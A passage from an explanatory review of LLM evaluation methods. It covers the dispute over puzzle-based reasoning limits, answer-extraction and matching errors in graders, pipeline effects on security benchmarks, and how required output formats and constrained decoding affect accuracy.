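| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Typically around 40 to 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Typically around 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Sometimes before 50 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Not in the revised study |

The list alone exceeds the limit only with 13 or more disks, but most models failed with fewer than nine. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues added the evidence about first wrong moves and removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. Truncation therefore cannot explain the main Tower of Hanoi result.

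Lawsen now argues that models shorten their answers because they expect the full answers to be too long. The evidence is a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some incomplete lists and some of the decline in reasoning length. It does not explain illegal moves near the beginning of a list, because a model that stopped early would leave a list that was unfinished but correct.

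In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original study marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those cases. They point out that most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

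Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. It reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, and had little trouble with boats for two. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, because a boat for four makes even a large puzzle easy, since one pair can row back and forth and fetch another pair each time.

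A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete the 31 moves for five disks without an error in 73% of attempts, but the 255 moves for eight disks in only 8%. A steady error rate could therefore produce a sharp fall in success between five and eight disks without any sudden loss of ability. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with sampling.

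This result rules out sampling as the main cause. Greedy decoding does not remove mistakes in the model's probabilities, however, and it makes many reasoning models more likely to loop. A constant error rate is a weaker explanation for River Crossing, because a model that got each move right 99% of the time would complete 11 moves in about 90% of attempts.

**Did the models know how to solve the puzzle?** Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate it precisely. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one does not show that a model can carry out the steps. Their own experiment, which put the algorithm in the prompt, also suggests that models have difficulty carrying out a method they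 already have. The two sides now disagree largely about whether carrying out a known method counts as reasoning.

Later experiments support the finding that models struggle with long sequences of moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested puzzles of up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens and found that the limit was not the main constraint. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write the move and the resulting position at each step, to distinguish errors in choosing a move from errors in keeping track of the disks.

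The puzzle size at which models fail varies between models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models often failed at River Crossing between the second and sixth difficulty levels, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did not show this pattern. The Apple results are good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 made errors when writing out long solutions without tools, but they do not establish a permanent limit on what language models can do.

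## Answers the grader cannot find

Grading software can mark a correct answer wrong, and format failures make this more likely. An extraction error, also called a parsing failure, occurs when the software finds no answer although a person would see one. A matching error occurs when the software finds the answer but treats it as different from an equivalent reference, such as "2.00" and "2". Matching errors can occur even when the model has followed the template exactly.

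Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues publish an example of each. Asked what "the ISA" was in a passage about identity, Llama-3 1B correctly answered that it was Identity Structure Analysis, but never wrote "Final answer:", so the software found no answer. On a geometry problem, Falcon-3 7B wrote "Final answer:" followed by the correct number, 45. But it wrote the number in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and the software did not match it to the plain 45 in the reference.

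### Four kinds of extractor

A grader can use text patterns to search a response for fixed wording. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 such patterns after looking at sample responses. Their software tries the patterns in order and keeps the first match.

Log-likelihood scoring does not use the written response. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option letter as the next token after "Answer:".

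A fine-tuned extractor is a language model trained to pick out the answer in a response, given the question and the options. Molfese and colleagues tested two versions of an extractor called xFinder: an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama and a 500-million-parameter model based on Qwen. Both can also return "No valid answer".

A judge model sees the reference answer as well and decides whether the response is right, which combines extraction and matching in one step.

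The correct option in the earlier question about pens is B) €8. Suppose a model answers, "The tempting choice is D because 12 × €2 = €24. But €2 buys a pack of three, so twelve pens cost eight euros." A person would record B. The table shows what each method would do, assuming the two language models work as intended.

| Method | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for "Final answer: X" | The words do not appear | Nothing |
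| The 18 patterns | One of them matches "is D" | D |
| Option probabilities | The software ignores the response | The model's first guess, perhaps D |
| Fine-tuned extractor | It connects "eight euros" with option B | B |
| Judge model | It compares "eight euros" with the reference | Right |

For numerical answers, software often offers a strict pattern and a flexible one. XTuner, a library for training language models, has both for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The strict rule accepts only a number that follows four hash signs, while the flexible rule takes the last number it finds. If the correct answer is 8, a response that ends "The answer is 8", without the hash signs, would fail under the strict rule and pass under the flexible one.

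| End of the response | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| #### 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The total is 8 euros. | Nothing | 8 |
| The total is 8 euros for 12 pens. | Nothing | 12 |

Small details of a rule can make the grader miss a correct answer. The strict pattern in Oumi, another training library, allows only digits, commas, points and a minus sign after the hash signs, so it would reject "#### €8". To save time, XTuner searches only the last 300 characters of a response, so it would miss an answer followed by a long closing remark. Both libraries use these rules to reward models during training. According to a comment in Oumi's code, the strict rule also tests formatting, so a model trained with it has to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

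### How often extractors agree with people

Molfese and colleagues compared three of these methods with human readers. They gave multiple-choice questions to eight instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. Four doctoral students read 1,000 of the responses, 250 for each of four types of prompt. They recorded which option each response meant, or that it had no valid answer for one of the five reasons listed earlier. The students did not know the correct answer or which model had written the response, and they accepted implied answers.

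The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two readers agree on a share p of the responses and would agree on a share c by chance alone, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). For example, agreement on 95% of responses, with 25% expected by chance, gives a kappa of 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Prompt | Text patterns | Option probabilities | xFinder, Llama | xFinder, Qwen | Between humans |
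|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 90.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning, then "Answer: [label]" | 84.3 | – | 89.7 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
| Only "Answer: [label]" | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Worked examples, no format requested | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

Agreement between the patterns and the human readers fell from 97.9 to 84.3 when the models reasoned first, even though both prompts asked for the same template. If chance agreement is about 25%, these scores correspond to agreement on roughly 98% and 88% of responses. A model that reasons first has more chances to depart from the template, and the extra text can produce more false matches. Both versions of xFinder also did worse on these responses. The human readers still agreed with one another almost perfectly, so most of the answers were clear to a person and the extractors were failing to find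 them. With only 250 responses per prompt, the small differences between the two versions of xFinder mean little.

The students marked 58 of the 1,000 responses as having no valid answer, including 29 of the 250 responses with reasoning. Ten of those 29 had reached the 512-token limit.

Extraction errors also affect some models much more than others. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, Molfese and colleagues scored the responses that included reasoning in two ways, with patterns and with xFinder, a family of extractors based on Llama and Qwen. Switching to xFinder raised the scores of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B by 5 to 6 percentage points, but those of the other five models by only 0.6 to 1.5. SmolLM2, one of those five, led Llama 2 by 7.5 points with patterns and by 3.0 with xFinder.

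### Extractors that supply their own answer

Some of the points that xFinder adds may be undeserved. Molfese and colleagues noticed that it sometimes returned a letter for responses in which people had found no valid answer, and suspected that it was answering the question itself. To test this, they replaced the response with text that listed all the options without choosing one, so the right output was always "No valid answer". One version was "The correct option is:" followed by every option.

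The Llama version of the extractor returned a letter for 15% to 59% of the MMLU-Redux questions, depending on the wording, and 68% to 75% of those letters were correct. The text contained no choice to extract, so the extractor must have answered the questions itself. The smaller Qwen version returned a letter for 43% to 97% of the questions, but only 23% to 29% of its letters were correct. That is close to chance on four options, so it seems to have been guessing.

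The researchers wrote these texts to provoke extraction errors, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary responses. The human annotations give a rough upper limit on how much such errors could inflate accuracy. If an extractor assigned a letter to all 58 invalid responses and three quarters of those letters were correct, accuracy over the 1,000 responses would rise by 4.4 points. For the prompt with reasoning, the same calculation gives 8.7 points. A separate problem is that xFinder misses nearly all responses whose reasoning contradicts their final answer.

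An extractor can also find answers in text that contains none. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark, SecEval, limited each response to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed and returned an error message. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because the extractor picked out letters from some of the error messages, and these happened to match the correct option. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

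On another benchmark, SECURE, the extractor took the first option letter anywhere in the response. Primus-Merged, an 8-billion-parameter security model, tended to write explanations instead of a bare letter and scored 48 points below comparable models. Part of that gap could be a real difference in ability, because Berriche and colleagues compared different models here instead of rescoring the same responses.

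### Extraction losses and matching losses

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how many points models lose to the two kinds of grader error. They scored the responses of their 36 models with text patterns, then compared those scores with the verdicts of a large judge model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. Eleven people checked 3,212 of the verdicts and agreed with 97.5%. In about a fifth of the 80 disagreements, the human reader was wrong.

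The next table shows how many percentage points higher or lower accuracy was under pattern scoring than under the judge. Each figure is an average over several benchmarks. In the reading tests, the model must answer with words from a passage. Ranks are among all 36 models.

| Model and type of test | Total change | From extraction | From matching | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |
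| Llama-3 8B, mathematics | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 | Up 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Qwen-3 4B, multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | Up 3.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, reading | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | Up 6.5 |

Llama-3 70B and Qwen-3 32B both lost a large share of their points. The software usually could not find Llama's answers on mathematics, while on multiple choice it nearly always found Qwen's answers but then failed to match them to the reference answers. The published pattern captures everything after "Final answer:" on the same line, so "Final answer: B) €8" would yield "B) €8", which is not identical to "B". Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many of the matching errors in the reading tests to overlong answers, which may also explain Qwen's losses.

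Larger models usually follow the template more reliably, but Llama-3 70B is an exception. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the software found no answer in 92.1% of the 70B model's responses, compared with 18.5% for the 8B version. The 70B model could follow a template, since the software found an answer in at least 99% of its responses on most of the multiple-choice tests.

A model's change in rank depends on how many points it loses relative to the others. Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points on the reading tests but rose 6.5 places, because many other models lost more. Gemma-3 4B rose on multiple choice because it lost no points. An error damages a ranking most when it affects only some models, as on GPQA, where Qwen-3 32B fell 26 places.

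Pattern scoring can also produce scores that are too high. On GPQA, Apertus 8B scored 5.8 points higher with pattern scoring than with the judge. The researchers do not explain the difference, but a pattern that matches only the final letter ignores anything else in the response that might lead a judge to reject it.

### Whether the token limit hides the answers

A response that reaches the 2,048-token limit before "Final answer:" also counts as a parsing failure, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues do not count truncated responses separately. Their figures still give a good indication of how much truncation matters. The extraction loss counts only responses that the judge accepted as correct but in which the software found no answer. Dividing that loss by the share of all responses without an extracted answer gives the fraction of those responses that the judge accepted as correct.

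| Model and test | No answer extracted | Points lost to extraction | Correct among those without an extracted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, GSM8K | 25.4% | 24.2 | 95% |
| Llama-3 70B, MATH | 92.1% | 71.5 | 78% |
| Ministral-3 14B, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 50.0 | 54% |
| Qwen-3 32B, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 6.7 | 13% |

Llama's failures were mostly format failures, because a truncated response seldom contains a finished answer. For Qwen-3 32B, by contrast, the software found an answer in 99.4% of GSM8K responses but only half of AIME responses, where solutions are much longer. Only 2 of the 15 AIME responses without an extracted answer were correct. Truncation most likely explains many of the other 13, and some may have got stuck in loops, since the models used greedy decoding.

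The limit therefore does not explain most of Llama's 29-point extraction loss, but it makes the raw rate of parsing failures a poor measure of how well a model follows a template, especially on hard problems.

### Better matching and trained judges

In February 2025, Hugging Face concluded that the mathematics scoring on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, was broken. It used Math-Verify, its own program for checking mathematical answers, to rescore all 3,751 models ever submitted (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

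Math-Verify does not eliminate matching errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used it for all their mathematics tests, and Falcon-3 7B still lost 24.1 points on MATH to matching errors. This may be partly due to how they combined Math-Verify with their extraction pattern, since the answer in their published example differs from the reference only in its LaTeX formatting.

Replacing the patterns with a judge model works well if the judge is capable enough. On MMLU, Qwen-3 14B agreed with the reference verdicts on 98.6% of responses, compared with 88.1% for the patterns. The 0.6B version agreed on only 50.2%, so a weak judge can be much worse than the patterns. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict did not make them more accurate.

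Large judges take a lot of compute to run, so Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier, BERT-as-a-Judge, on about a million verdicts from the large judge. It has 210 million parameters and takes about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop processor. They also tried using the classifier only when the pattern finds no answer, which takes less compute. The table shows how often each method agreed with the large judge.

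| Type of test | Patterns | Patterns, then classifier if nothing found | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Reading | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

Running the classifier only when the pattern extracts no answer reduces the number of classifier calls, but it recovers only a small part of the gain on multiple choice and reading because it doesn't correct matching errors. If the pattern extracts "B) €8" and that string fails to match the reference answer, the response is not sent to the classifier.

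The classifier learned from the same judge that supplied the reference verdicts, so these figures partly measure how well it imitates that judge. The researchers give ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) as an estimate of the classifier's agreement with people, where a is the share of responses on which the classifier agrees with the judge and r is the share on which the judge agrees with people. This assumes that the two kinds of disagreement are independent. For multiple choice, where a is 0.977 and r is 0.975, the estimate is about 95%.

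### Large errors in security benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues found that the choice of scoring rule can determine whether a model appears to fail completely. RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 security questions, reports three scores for the same responses without designating a main one. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match, which requires the whole response to equal the reference, and 80.0% under prefix match, which checks only how the response begins.

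Such large gaps are unusual. Different extraction or scoring rules changed the scores of eight of the ten models, but the median change was only 1.3 points. An evaluator who checked a few typical models might conclude that the rule has little effect and miss the one model whose score depends heavily on it.

A grader's extraction rule can also differ from the format its prompt requires. In one CTI-Bench task, models rate a software vulnerability with a standard code called a CVSS vector. The prompt requires the code on the last line, but the extractor takes the last code anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results in 30.4% of cases where at least one found a code, and in 96.5% of such cases for Primus-Merged.

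Sometimes the template causes the format failure. CyberMetric's template contained a placeholder where the answer should go, and four of the ten models misread it. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder into its response, two models mostly returned nothing, and another continued the instructions. All four gave valid responses once the researchers removed the placeholder. On RedSage-Bench, the software stopped each response at the first line break, which cut Qwen3.6 off during its reasoning. Its score rose by 85.9 points when the researchers let it finish and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer.

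Option probabilities are not a neutral alternative to extracting written answers, because the choice of method can reverse which model scores higher. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% with option probabilities and 45.7% when a pattern extracted its written answer. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with option probabilities and 85.9% with extraction.

Berriche and colleagues reran the benchmarks with consistent settings and a language model as the grader to see how such choices affect rankings. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose on all eight, by three to seven places. The new settings also changed prompts, decoding and token limits, so better extraction accounts for only part of the movement.

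In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to classify entries in security logs. The grader searched for the field name "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type", with a space instead of an underscore. The grader therefore discarded every threat classification and reported 0% accuracy. A more lenient grader scored the same outputs at 76%. Both graders could parse the "Severity" field, and accuracy on it was 58% under each.

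The field name explains the 0%, but may not explain all of the recovery to 76%. The lenient grader also merged detailed labels into broad categories, such as several kinds of SQL injection into one, which may have turned some mismatches into correct answers. The test had only 50 examples, and the 12 remaining errors were all four examples in each of three categories. Garware and Zisad attribute this pattern to how similar the attacks are, but the way the grader merged labels could also produce it.

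Whether a model should lose points for a format failure depends on what the test is for. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues regard following a format as an important ability that evaluators should measure separately from knowledge or reasoning. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks included format-following among the skills it was meant to test, so the lenient scores are closer to what those benchmarks claim to measure. But if a company's alert system searches only for "THREAT_TYPE", a model that writes "Threat Type" is useless to it until someone changes the model or the software, and a score of 0% accurately describes how the two work together.

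## Whether demanding a format lowers accuracy

A required format might also make a model choose the wrong answer, and a better grader could not correct that. The argument runs as follows:

1. A required format restricts what the model can write.
2. A model reasons by writing, because each token depends on the text before it.
3. A strict format therefore lowers the model's true accuracy as well as its measured accuracy.

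The conclusion follows only if the restriction reaches the text in which the model reasons. In the question about pens, for example, the evaluator could ask for the answer in any of these forms:

| Required format | What the model writes | Room to reason before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Template for the last line | Any text, then "Final answer: B" | As much as the token limit allows |
| Template and nothing else | "Final answer: B" | None |
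| JSON with the reasoning first | {"reasoning": "…", "answer": "B"} | Inside the reasoning field |
| JSON with the answer first | {"answer": "B", "reasoning": "…"} | None |

Prompts can't enforce these formats, and small models often fail to follow them, especially the less familiar ones. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested seven models on clinical notes, letting them choose what to extract. Between 60% and 100% of the JSON outputs were valid, compared with 39% to 62% of the XML outputs.

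Constrained decoding enforces a format by setting the probability of every token that would break it to zero and rescaling the rest before the model picks each token. Suppose the format allows only "Yes" or "No", and the model gives 12% to "Yes", 8% to "No" and 80% to words that would begin an explanation. After rescaling, "Yes" has a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. The output is certain to be valid, but the model has to answer without reasoning.

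### Separating wrong answers from unreadable ones

*LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) estimates true accuracy by dividing the share of responses that are both correct and in the right format by the share in the right format. If 80% of responses are in the right format and 60% of all responses are both correct and in the right format, the estimate is 75%. This assumes the model is right as often when it breaks the format as when it follows it. If it breaks the format mostly on hard questions, the estimate is too high.

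The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to mark its final answer in seven ways, such as bold type or double brackets. Its estimated accuracy on MMLU had a variance of 235.33 across the seven formats, a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Giving examples, repeating the format instruction and fine-tuning on formatted text reduced the variance to 0.71, a standard deviation of less than one point. All seven formats leave about the same room for reasoning, so the original differences probably had more to do with how familiar the model was with each format.

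### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made the claim that formats harm reasoning widely known. They tested models of that time with free text, with requests for structured formats, and with JSON mode, an API setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. They averaged the results for each condition over several prompt wordings. The table gives their results on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, when they requested JSON in the prompt without using JSON mode. The last column is the share of JSON responses that the software could not parse.

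| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, specified fields | Parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Claude's drop of 63 points is close to its rate of parsing errors, so most of it may be a format failure. Parsing errors could also account for much of Llama's drop, but not for GPT-3.5's. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors are not the main cause. On Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names, Llama scored 38 points lower in JSON than in free text, though only 0.15% of responses had parsing errors.

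The order of the fields explains part of the drop in accuracy. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in every Last Letter response, so the reasoning could not help. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer setting that enforces a specified set of fields. With this setting, accuracy was 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% for free text, and 86.1% on Last Letter, compared with 83.1%. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode kept the model from giving answers that were not on the list.

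In November 2024, .txt published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. The company makes software for constrained decoding, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Kurt objected mainly that the prompts for structured output and free text did not match. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama "You must use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. Free text also had the advantage of a second language model that extracted the answers. On one set of recorded responses, measured accuracy was 35% when a strict pattern extracted the answers, 57% with the second model, and 61% with a broader set of patterns.

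Kurt then ran Last Letter on Llama 3 8B with and without constrained decoding, using the same prompt for both and letting the model reason before answering. With a JSON prompt, accuracy was 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it. With a plain-text prompt, it was 66% without and 68% with. The test has 150 questions, so these gains amount to about six and three questions. They are too small to show that constrained decoding helps, but the results are good evidence that the very low JSON scores on this task came from the prompt.

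### What constrained decoding can and cannot damage

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that constrained decoding cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning must stay the same, and the format must allow the correct answer. Let P be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without constraints. At each token t of that answer, let Zₜ be the total probability of all the tokens that the format allows. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Zₜ, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

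P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Zₜ is greater than 1, so the result is at least P.

Suppose the correct answer is 8, and after reasoning the model gives 60% probability to "8", 10% to "12" and 30% to "eight". If the format allows only digits, masking removes "eight" and raises the probability of "8" to 60/70, or 86%. The proof's guarantee covers only measured accuracy, which treats "eight" as wrong because the format does not accept it. Measured accuracy therefore rises from 60% to 86%. But a person would accept "eight", so true accuracy falls from 90% to 86%.

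It also doesn't cover formats that constrain the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues note that such constraints can remove good lines of thought as well as bad ones, so their effect is unpredictable. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" generally raised their mathematics scores, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the 2026 AIME problems by 6.6%.

In one experiment, six Qwen models wrote out their reasoning on Last Letter, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, then extracted the answers. Constrained decoding in this second step raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points when the answer was plain text and by 1.1 to 2.7 points when it was JSON. The constraint also required exactly four letters, which ruled out some wrong answers, so the gains do not measure the effect of format alone. Nguyen and colleagues found that such limits on content helped more consistently than limits on form.

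### The request and the enforcement

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, used the same format prompts with and without constrained decoding to test whether accuracy falls because of the request or the enforcement. They compared both conditions with free text on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and each had a place for reasoning before the answer. If the software could not parse a response, they searched the text for the answer, and on mathematics a language model judged whether it was equivalent to the reference. Unreadable answers therefore explain little of the loss in accuracy.

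Across six open models with reasoning mode off, average accuracy was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not increase accuracy. The next table gives the average change from free text, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| Model | Free-text accuracy | Format requested | Format enforced |
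|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only requested a format. But when XML was enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of the answer. Enforced JSON caused no such loss. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's structured-output training focused on JSON.

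Models also tend to write less when they have to fill in a structure. The structured response was shorter than the free one in 71% of pairs. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the structured response was much shorter or much longer. This fits the idea that the format disrupts visible reasoning, but the comparison does not show that the change in length caused the errors.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. On 200 GSM8K problems, requesting JSON had little effect on accuracy or improved it, while enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, on harder mathematics problems, and it lost 9.1 points when they requested JSON and 15.6 when they enforced it. The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference, though the prompts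 and the enforcement software differed too. The effect of enforcement evidently depends on the model, the format and the software, so results from one combination don't reliably predict results from another.

The largest losses occur when an interface leaves no room for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on hard mathematics problems in four ways:

| How the model had to respond | Accuracy |
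|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 60% |
| JSON mode with no specified fields | 51% |
| Detailed JSON instructions in the prompt | 34% |
| Forced function call | 10% |

A function call is a structured message that a model sends to other software. When the API forced the model to make one, the model in practice wrote only the field values, with no reasoning before them. The 9-point gap between free text and JSON mode was not statistically significant. The typical response was longer under the detailed instructions than in free text (852 tokens compared with 752), so shortening the response cannot be the only way a format lowers accuracy.

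### A template for the last line

A template for only the last line is much less restrictive, and it is the format most relevant to ordinary test questions. Molfese and colleagues report that models scored 1.7 points higher on MMLU-Redux when the prompt set no format than when it required the exact form "Answer: [label]". The gap was 2.5 points in science and mathematics subjects, with little difference in the humanities.

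These prompts differ in more than format, because the strict one leaves no room for reasoning. A third prompt asked for reasoning and then the same template. The table shows averages of the eight models' published scores for each of two kinds of extractor.

| Prompt | Text patterns | xFinder |
|---|---|---|
| No format | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Reasoning, then "Answer: [label]" | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Only "Answer: [label]" | 57.7% | 57.9% |

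When xFinder extracted the answers, the models did best if they could reason before using the template. This suggests that they lost points because they didn't reason first, not because of the template. Extracting answers with text patterns hides the difference because the patterns miss more answers in longer responses. xFinder may exaggerate it, since it sometimes supplies an answer when the response has none. People found no valid answer in 16 of 250 responses to the prompt without a format, compared with 5 of 250 for the strict template. If xFinder had supplied correct letters for five of the extra 11, it would have added 2 points.

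The argument at the start of this section therefore holds for formats that remove or disrupt the reasoning, but there is little evidence that it holds for a template that applies only to the last line.

### Whether reasoning makes models ignore the format

Reasoning may also make a model worse at following format instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Thinking Fails* using IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that software can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. They judged only the final answer, so rule violations in the reasoning did not count. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

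Whether reasoning helps a model follow a format depends on the type of rule. Li and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning often helped models produce valid JSON or put the whole answer in quotation marks. It hurt when a model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added an explanation that broke one. An answer template is closer to the structural rules that reasoning helped with, so the overall decline on IFEval does not mean that reasoning models will omit "Final answer:" more often. An extra remark after the answer could still cause extraction errors.

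Models also paid less attention to the rules when they reasoned first. That could explain the decline, but the researchers did not test this by changing the attention. A classifier trained to decide when the model should reason recovered much of the loss, raising Llama 3 8B's score to 69.7%.

Rules about the reasoning itself are much harder to enforce by prompting. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with one rule about language, length, JSON, capital letters, commas or a closing disclaimer. The models followed the rule 15.6% of the time when it applied to their separate reasoning text and 57.3% of the time when it applied to an explanation in the main response. No model wrote its separate reasoning in JSON when instructed to.

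The 15.6% is harmless for most graders, because they extract the answer from the main response, but it matters to an evaluator who wants to check the reasoning with software. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20B on reasoning that followed the rules, which raised compliance from 11% to 27% but lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. The researchers attribute the loss to overfitting on training questions unlike those in the test, so it is not clear that following the rules made the model reason worse.

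### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and impose the format only on the answer. In the two-step version, the model first answers in ordinary text, then it or another model converts the answer into the required structure. Lee and colleagues compared this with writing the structure directly in 72 combinations of model, task and format. The two-step method was significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It needs a second model call and roughly twice as many tokens.

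Some of that gain probably comes from the model answering a second time. On the graduate science questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher after reformatting than with free text alone. Changing an answer's format should not make it more accurate, but the second prompt also contained the task, so the model could correct its answer or supply a missing one.

Turning on reasoning mode also separates the two jobs, because the model reasons before it starts on the structure. This gave a larger average gain of 9.2 points, but made results significantly worse in 11 of the 72 combinations. Reasoning length depended mostly on the question and little on the required format, which may be why the method works even though the prompt still requests a structure.

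A variant of the two-step method uses only one call. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as the end token. Generation then continues under constrained decoding, and the model adds a short JSON answer. In one example, Llama 3 8B reasoned about dancers who change partners and ended with the name "Helga" but no option letter. The added JSON gave the letter, A. This method uses 10 to 20 extra tokens. On three reasoning tasks with two models, it scored higher than the two-step method in five of six comparisons.

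As with Answer Regeneration, the added answer may be a guess if the reasoning had not reached a conclusion, so an evaluator needs to record how the free text ended.

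## Reasoning that contradicts the stated answer

An answer can follow the template exactly and still be unusable because the reasoning before it supports a different answer. Molfese and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked which continent has yielded the most Venus figurines, small prehistoric statues of women. The model wrote that most came from Europe, which was option A and correct, but then ended with "Answer: B. Africa".

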